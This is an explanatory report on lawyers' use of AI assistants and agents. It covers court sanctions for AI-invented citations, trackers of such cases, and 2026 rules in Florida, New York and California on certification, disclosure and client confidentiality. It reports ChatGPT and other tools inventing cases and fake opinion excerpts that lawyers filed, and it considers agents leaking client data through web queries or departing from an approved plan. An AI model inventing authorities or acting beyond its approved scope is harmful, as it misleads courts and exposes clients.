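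Selective approval doesn't fully match the bars' guidance. California's guidance makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", but elsewhere it lists "actions" separately from "outputs". So Ortiz could reasonably conclude that she must review the finished outline but needn't approve each step that produced it, such as opening a repair log. Oregon's bar advises lawyers to subject an agent's autonomous actions to approval, but that can't sensibly cover every line of a live chat. The bar also calls for prompt review of communications, which suggests that it expects lawyers to read many of them after they are sent.

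Firms can also reduce the number of approvals by removing abilities that the assistant doesn't need. For example, a drafts-only email connector lets it write emails but not send them. Ortiz could approve a plan at the start of a task and the finished work at the end, instead of 50 separate steps, as long as the software stops the assistant from departing from the plan.

A firm can check for itself whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could look in the log for rushed approvals, such as one person approving forty requests in two minutes. It could also occasionally plant a harmless test, such as a draft addressed to a fictitious engineer, and count how often reviewers stop it. If they approved most of the planted drafts, the firm would need to require fewer approvals or set tighter limits on the assistant.

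## What courts have punished, and whom

If a lawyer files a brief citing a case that an AI assistant invented, the judge can penalise the lawyer without waiting for a complaint to the disciplinary authority. Judges have issued more than 2,000 decisions about invented material in court papers. They have had to decide how to divide the blame among the lawyer who used the AI, the colleagues who signed the brief and the firm that employed them, and sometimes whether the client should lose the case.

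### The powers judges use

In federal civil cases, most of these penalties rest on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. Castel (2023) held in *Mata v. Avianca* that a fake opinion is not existing law. The judge can strike the paper, reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine or refer her to the disciplinary authority, but may go no further than deterrence requires.

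The test for sanctions depends on who raises the problem. An opponent must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and the judge can then penalise the lawyer if it was merely unreasonable. A judge who acts unprompted gives the lawyer no such period, so in New York's federal courts that judge must find subjective bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth.

Courts can also use their inherent power over their own proceedings to punish conduct outside Rule 11, such as lying at a hearing, but this again requires bad faith. A federal statute, Section 1927, lets a judge charge a lawyer for costs she caused by dragging out a case unreasonably and vexatiously. A lawyer who disobeys a court order or interferes with justice can be jailed for contempt. State courts have their own equivalents of Rule 11, such as Rule 137 in Illinois and section 128.7 of California's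 Code of Civil Procedure.

### Mata v. Avianca and the cost of concealment

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the filing deadline, then asked for supporting cases, which it made up. Schwartz couldn't appear in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief in March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases.

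Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, "Varghese", began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's claim over being bumped from an overbooked flight. To get more time, LoDuca had told the court he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one going away. Nobody admitted using ChatGPT until May 25, three weeks after Castel threatened sanctions.

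Castel wrote that things would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted in March or April what they had done. He found that both had acted in bad faith, Schwartz because he had searched for Varghese, failed to find it and kept quiet about that, and LoDuca because he had made no inquiry at all. Castel reasoned that a poor check might be merely unreasonable, but signing with no check was bad faith. By that reasoning, if Ortiz read all 40 cases in a brief and misjudged one, she would be in a far better position than a lawyer who had read none.

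Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In setting the amount, he considered the lawyers' remorse, their clean records, the bad publicity and the training their firm had arranged. The total might have been much higher if Avianca's lawyers had asked for their fees.

### A hand-off between two firms

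In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, a lawyer used AI tools, including two products built for lawyers, to outline a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who turned it into a brief without knowing that AI had supplied the citations. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way.

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, couldn't find two of the cases the lawyers had cited and asked about them. The lawyers sent a revised brief that still contained other AI errors. According to Futurism's *If You Can't Pay the Fine, Don't Do the Crime*, Wilner found "numerous false, inaccurate, and misleading legal citations and quotations" and ordered the two firms to pay $31,000. He did not penalize any individual lawyer.

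Each firm could assume that the other had done the checking. Ortiz would face the same risk if she received an outline from a lawyer at another firm, or if her paralegal passed on the assistant's work without saying where it came from. A specialist product does not remove the risk either. In Connecticut, according to the court's *Sanctions Order*, the lawyer David Stich filed fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool.

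### Removal from the case

A federal judge in Alabama went beyond fines in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One partner added unverified citations from ChatGPT to two motions a colleague had drafted. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that the judge reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also required them to show her order to their other clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their pending cases.

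The judge, Anna Manasco, sanctioned three lawyers, including the head of the practice group, whose name was on the motions although he hadn't reviewed the citations. She released the firm and two other lawyers on the team. She found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent and respond to such misconduct. The motions concerned evidence-gathering, which Rule 11 doesn't cover, so Manasco used her inherent power. That helped the firm, because Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

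### When the client loses the case

In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment against Affable in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing false citations. Flycatcher had sued Affable and other online sellers over its trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims in June 2025. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases Feldman had cited didn't exist, and eight real ones didn't contain the words he had quoted.

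MacMull gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and then falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. MacMull alerted Failla, who demanded an explanation. In his response, Feldman compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and contrasted his own conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, using a quotation from an article about that case. In August he submitted another brief, which also cited an invented case.

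At a hearing, Feldman said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI checking, and that the checking had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him, and added that even on his own account he had broken Rule 11, because he had cited cases without reading them. That reasoning would also apply to a lawyer who let an agent revise a finished brief and then filed it without rereading the cases.

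Before ending a case as a sanction, the court weighs five factors: whether the lawyer acted in intentional bad faith, how much he harmed others, whether there was a pattern of misconduct, whether he corrected the problem, and whether he is likely to repeat it. Failla found that all five weighed against Feldman. She struck his filings and entered judgment for Flycatcher, with damages to be decided later.

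The result was harsh on Affable. Rule 11 doesn't let a judge fine a client for its lawyer's bad legal arguments, yet Affable lost its whole defence, and nothing in the opinion suggests it knew what Feldman was doing. Failla relied on the long-standing principle that lawyers' acts bind their clients, and wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions. But she didn't explain why removing Feldman and letting Affable hire another lawyer wouldn't have been enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

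Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge who had ended a case over false AI citations ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. The lawyer who filed them had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect. This is almost certainly *Flycatcher*, since the facts match so closely.

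Milder orders also harm clients. In *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), the court dismissed a lawsuit after the plaintiff's lawyer repeatedly relied on invented authorities. Law360's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that let a defendant refile a motion without the false citations but barred it from replacing them with new authority or argument. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case after finding AI errors in both sides' briefs, so both parties needed new lawyers.

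### Colleagues, local counsel and the firm

Lawyers who sign a brief usually can't avoid punishment by saying that somebody else wrote it. In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed a brief that cited a nonexistent lawsuit and included made-up quotations, and the judge penalised all five. The lawyer who had added the AI citations received the heaviest penalty. SC Lawyers Weekly reports that he had to pay $5,000, lost his permission to appear in the case and had to report himself to the disciplinary authority in his home state.

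A lawyer who wants to appear in another state's court often needs local counsel, a lawyer licensed there, to join the filing, sometimes only hours before it is due. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. LoDuca had also signed another lawyer's work without checking it, but he misled the court about it.

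Blaming a junior lawyer doesn't remove the senior lawyer's duty either. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer facing possible sanctions admitted she had been wrong to rely on a draft and fired the junior attorney at her firm, but she still had to answer for the motion herself.

Judges have treated firms much less consistently than signers:

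| Case | Lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York federal court | Two owed $5,000 jointly with the firm | Jointly liable |
| *Lacey*, California federal court | No personal penalty | Two firms paid about $31,000 |
| *Johnson*, Alabama federal court | Three reprimanded and removed, two released | Released |
| Chicago Housing Authority, Illinois state court | The signer paid $10,000 | $49,500 |
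| New York state appeal | $8,000 | $2,500 |
| Delaware Chancery case | $2,500 | No penalty |

In the Chicago case, a motion cited one fake case. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that the judge penalised the lawyer and his firm, Goldberg Segalla, for misusing AI and for making false representations to the court. The New York penalties, which Loudon (2026) describes, went to a fund that compensates clients whose lawyers have cheated them.

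The Delaware fine appears to concern a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the state's best-known firms. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* doesn't name the firm, but reports that the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The court spared the firm, which had a written policy and had given AI training to over 200 staff. That outcome and *Johnson* suggest that preparation can protect a firm even when it fails to prevent the error. It doesn't protect the lawyer, and if anything, the chair of an AI subcommittee has less excuse than anyone else for not checking.

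### What raises or lowers the penalty

Judges punish what a lawyer does after an error at least as heavily as the error itself. The Delaware lawyer had attributed quotations to real decisions that didn't contain them. When he learned of this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the decisions. The remaining inaccuracies were harder to find than the false quotations because an opponent would have to read the decisions rather than search their text.

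In an Oregon case, a lawyer's attempt to hide his errors was more expensive. ABA Journal describes three briefs that contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge said that after the other side pointed these out, one of the lawyers, Brigandi, "attempted a cover-up" by quietly deleting the false material and refiling. He had to pay $80,000 in attorney fees and about $15,000 in fines.

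Courts also weigh repetition heavily. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* compares *Flycatcher* with a New York state case, *LeTennier*, in which the lawyer also kept using flawed research methods after the first errors were discovered. Courts also consider the number of errors and the lawyer's attitude. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court fined him and referred him to the state bar.

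An apology helps, but it doesn't always prevent a finding of bad faith. In a Connecticut trademark dispute between taco restaurants, a lawyer who had filed two error-ridden motions expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work. The judge still found subjective bad faith and fined him $3,500, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*.

If Ortiz found a false citation in a brief she had already filed, the orders suggest that she should tell the court and her opponent the same day, withdraw the affected argument, read every other authority in the brief, and offer to pay for the other side's wasted time. She shouldn't substitute new citations without disclosing the change.

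### England and Wales

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases together in *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had filed research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases it cited didn't exist. A lawyer has to check a client's research just as she would check research done by AI.

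The judges set out possible responses, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start any, partly because she was very junior. They referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps against misuse, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had.

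The problem continued after the warning. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling. In another matter, a senior prosecutor cited a case that seems to have come from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the guest post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). Lawyers can therefore file AI errors without choosing to use an AI product.

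### Discipline

Professional discipline can affect the rest of a lawyer's career, unlike a court sanction, which ends with the case. Mohebbi and Brewer report that in April 2026 the State Bar of California publicised three disciplinary matters involving AI misuse and fabricated authorities in court filings, conduct that judges were already punishing.

That overlap is unsurprising, because judges make many of the referrals. A judge who finds 46 false citations can send the disciplinary authority a written decision that already proves most of the case. A client who suspects that her medical records passed through a badly protected AI tool has no comparable evidence to send.

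### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count. Vaquill reports that his database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. In May 2025, it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the total is not the number of lawyers involved or punished. It also omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with in a brief remark at a hearing.

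The total can vary widely depending on which cases are counted. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), reached its hundredth case in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau's lower figure covers only England and Wales in 2026, but includes AI problems other than false citations.

None of these trackers measures how often lawyers file false citations. To find that rate, a researcher would need to check a random sample of briefs, including those that no judge had questioned.

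### No known penalty for a leak

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a court or disciplinary authority punishing a lawyer for leaking client information through an AI tool, or for an action an AI agent took without a lawyer's review, such as sending an email or filing a document. Charlotin's database wouldn't include cases about leaks, because he collects only decisions about hallucinated content. There may also be discipline that isn't public, since many authorities keep complaints confidential until they bring formal charges.

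Two English cases come close. The immigration tribunal's remark about referring lawyers who upload client papers to ChatGPT came in a case about false citations. In a serious assault case, a police officer put a transcript of interviews with the mother into Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. In Bot Mutiny's account, the judges objected to how he produced the statement, not to where he sent the transcript.

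One likely reason for the gap is that false citations are easier to discover than leaks. A brief goes to an opponent who wants to find fault with it. MacMull listed Feldman's errors in two days, and anyone with a legal database could confirm them. If Ortiz's assistant put her client's name and injury into a web search, the only trace might be a line in a search company's log. The client wouldn't see that line, the forklift company would have no reason to report the leak, and Ortiz might never learn of it.

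The law also makes false citations easier to punish than leaks. A false citation almost proves the breach by itself, because a lawyer who had looked up the case would have found nothing. Rule 1.6(c) requires only reasonable efforts to prevent a leak, so a disciplinary authority would have to show what went wrong inside the software and that a careful lawyer would have prevented it. Judges mostly use Rule 11, which applies to papers filed in court and not to a firm's software settings.

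Another possibility is that harmful leaks through AI tools are rare, but the absence of published cases is only weak evidence for this. If each leak had a 1 percent chance of leading to a published penalty, there would still be a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no published case after 100 leaks, and about a 5 percent chance after 300. Claims data from malpractice insurers and notices that firms send to clients after a breach would be much better evidence than court decisions, because they don't depend on an opponent noticing the leak.

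The lack of cases involving agents may also reflect timing. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. Courts rule months after the conduct, and the Delaware magistrate judge was ruling on a brief from the year before. Some existing cases may also have involved agents without anyone noting it. If an agent researched and drafted a brief with invented cases, the judge would probably describe the result as a false citation and might never ask how many steps the software had taken alone.

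A firm that based its priorities on the published penalties would spend almost all its effort on checking citations. Those checks are worthwhile, but they would not stop a connector from exposing 800 clients' files.

### Whether penalties deter

After *Mata*, the software developer Willison (2025) expected the publicity to keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called this naive. Judge Manasco reasoned similarly in *Johnson* that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many cases for her to cite.

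The growth in cases is poor evidence that sanctions fail to deter lawyers. Charlotin added just over 30 cases in May 2025, and between then and October 2026 his total rose by 2,055, or about 125 a month. But the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI for work more than doubled between Heidrick's 2025 and 2026 figures, opponents and judges learned to look for false citations, and some of the added cases were probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. Most of the cases also involve people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. Lawyers might be filing fewer false citations per AI-assisted brief than in 2023, even though the total has risen.

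The evidence that financial penalties are rising is mixed. The largest have grown from $5,000 in *Mata* to about $95,000 for Brigandi, but $80,000 of Brigandi's total was the other side's attorney fees, which nobody requested in *Mata*. Recent fines of $2,500 and $3,500 are also lower than the one in *Mata*. The clearer change is that some judges now also remove lawyers, refer them for discipline or end the case.

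Feldman's conduct is better evidence than the totals, because he knew about *Mata* and wrote to Failla about it. Neither that case nor her direct warnings stopped him. But he is an extreme example, and no database records the lawyers who read about *Mata* and began checking their citations.

A fine can deter only a lawyer who thinks she might be at risk. Suppose that checking 40 citations at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours and costs a lawyer $2,000 of her time. If there is a 40 percent chance that the brief contains a false citation, and a 50 percent chance that someone notices, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $1,000, which is less than the cost of checking. A $30,000 penalty has an expected cost of $6,000, so checking would be cheaper. But Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could invent a case, and a lawyer who sees no risk will put the expected cost of any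 fine at zero.

Better detection might therefore do more than heavier fines. If every court checked the citations in each new brief against a database on the day of filing, a lawyer would learn of a false one before her opponent had spent a week on it, and she could no longer hope that nobody would look. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, already offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. A database check would catch invented cases but not misdescriptions of real ones, and it would not prevent leaks.

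## From advice to binding rules

Most of what bar bodies have written about AI is advice, but some of it became enforceable in 2026. New York's court system and Florida's Supreme Court adopted rules on what people certify when they sign a court paper. California's legislature passed a statute that also limits what lawyers may enter into AI systems.

### What a signature certifies

Anyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court represents that they have read it, believe there are good grounds for it and aren't filing it to cause delay. *In re* (2026), a Florida Supreme Court order of May 28, added a fourth representation, that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on June 15.

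The statement about good grounds covers only what the signer knows and believes, but the statement about authorities isn't limited in that way. A lawyer who looked up 40 cases but missed one false reference has therefore made a false representation. The judge may sanction her, but only after giving her notice and a chance to be heard. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, contempt, striking of the document, dismissal of the proceedings, and costs and attorney fees.

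The new statement applies whether or not the signer used AI, so it also covers a false citation copied from an old brief. A judge could read "accurately cited" as covering only the case's name and reference, or as also covering what the court decided. Only the wider reading would cover a real case that the filing misdescribes.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules from June 1. Part 161 permits lawyers and parties to use AI and offers a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. Only the model rule contains a certification about AI, so the certification applies only in courts that adopt that rule.

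Where a court has adopted the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and verify for herself that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Her signature certifies that she did the review and that the paper contains no such material. If the court finds otherwise, she may face "sanction or other remedial action". "Other material" probably includes invented quotations, but is less likely to include a real case that the brief misdescribes.

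The model rule applies only to people who used AI, but Part 161 defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations in pursuit of human goals. That arguably includes the ranking of results in a legal database. If so, the rule would cover nearly all papers.

Loudon finds it surreal that Florida needed to write its new sentence down, since lawyers should obviously rely on real authority. The New York State Bar Association's article *AI and the Courts* similarly describes Part 161 as largely reflecting existing duties, and notes that questions remain about how courts will enforce them. Judge Castel indeed needed no such rule to sanction the lawyers in *Mata*. But Florida's court adopted its rule for a practical reason, to replace a collection of local orders on AI with one statewide rule. It did so before inviting comments, which were due by August 11, so it may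 yet change the wording.

### People without lawyers

Both states apply their rules to people who represent themselves. A Florida tenant who relies on a free chatbot and cites one invented case could in principle have her whole case dismissed.

Williams argues that New York's certification requirement most burdens the people least able to comply with it. He cites research that low-income Americans get too little help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. AI may be the only help that people without lawyers have, and he finds no research on whether they can judge the quality of its legal writing. He also cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026.

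But these litigants account for most of the decisions in Charlotin's database, so exempting them would leave most of the problem unaddressed. An opponent also wastes just as much time looking for a fake case, whoever cited it. A sensible judge would use the discretion both rules allow, and might strike a tenant's fake citation but let her claim continue. Florida's order still lets courts warn people about AI and sanctions, and the warning would help the tenant more if it came with the filing instructions.

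### Whether to disclose the use of AI

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had required filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their papers were accurate. *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database listed 54 Florida cases by early June. The Florida Supreme Court called the circuits' orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. It now bars the state's courts from imposing such requirements, whether through local orders, policies or individual judges' practices.

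New York's policy is that lawyers and parties shouldn't have to disclose AI use when they submit papers, because their duties are the same whichever tools they use. A judge may still ask about AI use later, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, which describes the policy as proposed.

California, by contrast, will require its lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court" from January 1, 2027, under Senate Bill 574. The bill's sponsors seem to have added this duty late. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported that lawyers wouldn't necessarily have to disclose their use of AI. By September, a summary in California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) listed disclosure first among the bill's requirements. The enacted text contains the duty, though some accounts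 of the law omit it.

Individual judges have also issued their own orders. TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* describes a federal bankruptcy judge in California who requires lawyers to disclose AI drafting and certify that they have independently verified all the content.

The best argument for disclosing AI use is that it would help judges and opponents, who have limited time, decide which filings to check closely. In *Mata*, nobody admitted using ChatGPT until almost three months after the brief was filed, and disclosure at the start might have saved the court and both sides trouble. Having to disclose might also remind a lawyer to check her citations.

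But disclosure becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers use AI for 80 of every 100 briefs and that four of the 80 contain false citations. A judge who checks only the disclosed briefs has to check up to 80 to find those four, and will miss any whose authors didn't disclose their AI use. A lawyer who doesn't read the cases she cites may not be careful about disclosure either.

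California's wording makes this worse because it sets no minimum level of AI use below which disclosure isn't required. If Maya Ortiz practised there and her assistant only renumbered the exhibits to a motion, she would apparently have to disclose that. Firms will probably add a standard sentence to every document, and judges will stop noticing it. The statute doesn't require the lawyer to name the tool, describe the task or explain how she checked the result, any of which would be more useful.

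A bare disclosure statement seems unlikely to give away strategy, though some lawyers may worry that it will. Judge Dominguez Braswell ordered a litigant to name his AI tool because the litigant couldn't explain how the name would reveal anything.

### California's limit on client information

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, after both chambers passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. California will be one of the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight reported in Carolino (2026), *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

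The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars a lawyer from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access is restricted to her and to people she has authorised, who must be "under obligations to protect the confidentiality of the information". News summaries describe this as a ban on putting client information into "public" AI systems, but the test is who can see the information. A paid product could therefore fail it if one of the provider's subcontractors has access and no duty of confidentiality.

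A client's consent doesn't appear to change this. Under Rule 1.6 and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, the injured warehouse worker could agree to let Ortiz put his records into a self-learning tool. But SB 574 has no exception for consent, so a California lawyer whose tool fails the access test seemingly can't use it for the worker's records, even if the worker signs a detailed and accurate consent form.

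It's unclear how the statute applies to tool calls. Suppose Ortiz's assistant keeps everything in a well-protected account but sends a web query containing the maintenance manager's name and the suspected fault. She could argue that she entered the information only into the assistant, and that an ordinary search engine isn't generative AI. A disciplinary authority could answer that access isn't restricted if the assistant passes the information to a search company with no duty to anyone. The authority's reading fits the statute's purpose better, and a cautious lawyer would configure her connectors to satisfy it.

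The statute also lists types of personal identifying information, including medical and financial information, dates of birth, and the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses. ComplexDiscovery expects security teams to use this list to write controls on prompts. Software can recognise a Social Security number fairly reliably. It would have much more trouble with Ortiz's theory about the mast chain, which is also confidential but has no fixed format.

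The sentence "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence" could cover what an agent does as well as what it receives. The legislature didn't define delegation. Holland & Knight thinks lawyers may still use AI for research, drafting, discovery review and correspondence, as long as they remain responsible for the legal judgment. On that view, Ortiz's assistant could draft the message to her engineer, but an agent that decided on its own whether to accept a settlement offer would almost certainly violate the rule. An intake agent that tells a tenant whether she has a case might also violate it.

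### How California will enforce the statute

The duties in SB 574 are split between two codes, which affects who can enforce them. The rule on citations amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's equivalent of Rule 11. Every citation in a court paper must have been "personally verified" by a lawyer responsible for submitting the paper. ComplexDiscovery considers this the part of the bill most likely to come up in a sanctions motion.

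Holland & Knight points out that this covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an earlier brief. A partner therefore can't rely on a paralegal's check unless a lawyer responsible for the filing has also checked the citations. The judge can sanction the lawyers and usually their firm, but must first give them 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Under this rule, the lawyers in *Mata* could have avoided sanctions by withdrawing the brief as soon as Avianca challenged it.

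The citation rule in section 128.7 doesn't apply to discovery motions, the kind of filing that contained the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. The rule also refers only to verification by an attorney, so it fits awkwardly when people represent themselves, although they still certify that their legal arguments have a proper basis.

The limits on client information, the ban on delegation and the duty to disclose AI use are in the State Bar Act, so a lawyer who breaks them mainly faces professional discipline. A lawyer could also be disciplined for false citations in a discovery motion, because the Act separately requires reasonable steps to verify AI output. Leaks are much harder to discover than false citations, so the most protective part of California's law may be the part that the state enforces least often. A client might still use that part in a malpractice case to argue what a careful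 lawyer would have done.

### California's proposed comments

The State Bar of California has separately tried to move its advice into the conduct rules. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the bar to consider adding its 2023 guidance to the comments on those rules. In its letter, which Mohebbi and Brewer attached to their May 2026 memo to the bar's trustees, the court also asked the bar to consider lawyers' use of "agentic AI". The trustees approved the revised guidance in May. In March, the bar's ethics committee had proposed new comments on competence (Rule 1.1), communication (1.4), confidentiality (1.6), candour to the court (3.3) and supervision (5.1 and 5.3).

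LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) noted that the proposals would add the first specific AI obligations to California's rules. But the obligations would be in comments, which are not a basis for discipline under California's Rule 1.0, so a lawyer could be disciplined only under the rule that a comment helps to interpret.

After the first round of public comments, the committee rewrote three of the six proposals. The March wording below comes from Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026), and the June wording comes from the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

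| Rule | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Independently review and verify any AI output used for a client | Exercise professional judgment over all aspects of AI use, including inputs and outputs |
| 1.4, communication | Inform the client when AI use presents a significant risk or materially affects the representation | Keep evaluating what the client needs to know, given the technology, its risks and the client's sophistication |
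| 1.6, confidentiality | "Reveal" includes exposing information to AI where this creates a material risk of misuse | The risk must be substantial, and the lawyer should consider retention, training, security and outside access |

The committee left its other proposals unchanged. Under them, lawyers would verify that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", managers would make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and supervisors would instruct staff in using it.

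Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the June version as raising the threshold for confidentiality violations and broadening the competence requirements. The higher threshold would help a lawyer whose assistant is well contained. If passing a file to a secure provider creates no substantial risk of misuse, she isn't revealing it, which largely removes the argument over consent. She would still have to satisfy SB 574, which has an access test and no risk threshold.

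### Responses to the proposals

Public responses ranged from support to criticism that the committee had missed the point of the court's letter. Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) supported the rulemaking. Midpage sells AI research and drafting software to law firms and promotes its links to sources, so a duty to verify suits its product.

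In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) points out that the draft never uses the term "agentic AI", although the court had named it. He asks what a lawyer must verify when an agent makes many decisions before producing a document. A lawyer who checks only the final document might miss an error in an earlier step, but checking every step would mean redoing the work. Stephens, a director at a company that sells services to lawyers, warns that a strict reading requiring every step to be checked could make legal agents uneconomic. Firms that work in several states might then apply California's limits everywhere.

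He was quoting the March wording, which the committee had replaced three weeks before his article appeared. The replacement is more open to his objection, though, because "all aspects" sounds broader than "any output". He describes one possible outcome as an exception under which thoroughly verifying an agent's final output would be enough. That might work for a research memo, but it wouldn't protect a client whose medical records an agent had emailed to a stranger halfway through the task.

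Morris (2026), a California lawyer writing in his individual capacity, makes a more workable suggestion in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*. He would limit the duty to "material aspects" of AI use and extend it expressly to recommendations, decisions and actions. The review required would depend on the task's importance, the system's autonomy and access, how traceable its sources were, whether anyone outside would act on the result, and what harm an error could cause. Ortiz wouldn't need to inspect how the assistant ranked her emails, but she would need to know whether it had left out the oldest repair logs.

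Morris also wants the comments on supervision to list controls for agents, such as requiring a person to approve filings, important outside messages and irreversible actions in advance. Managers would be responsible for vetting and configuring tools, and individual lawyers could reasonably rely on the tools their firm had approved unless they saw warning signs. Responsibility for the settings of the docket agent that runs at 2 a.m. would then no longer depend on finding the lawyer who was using it.

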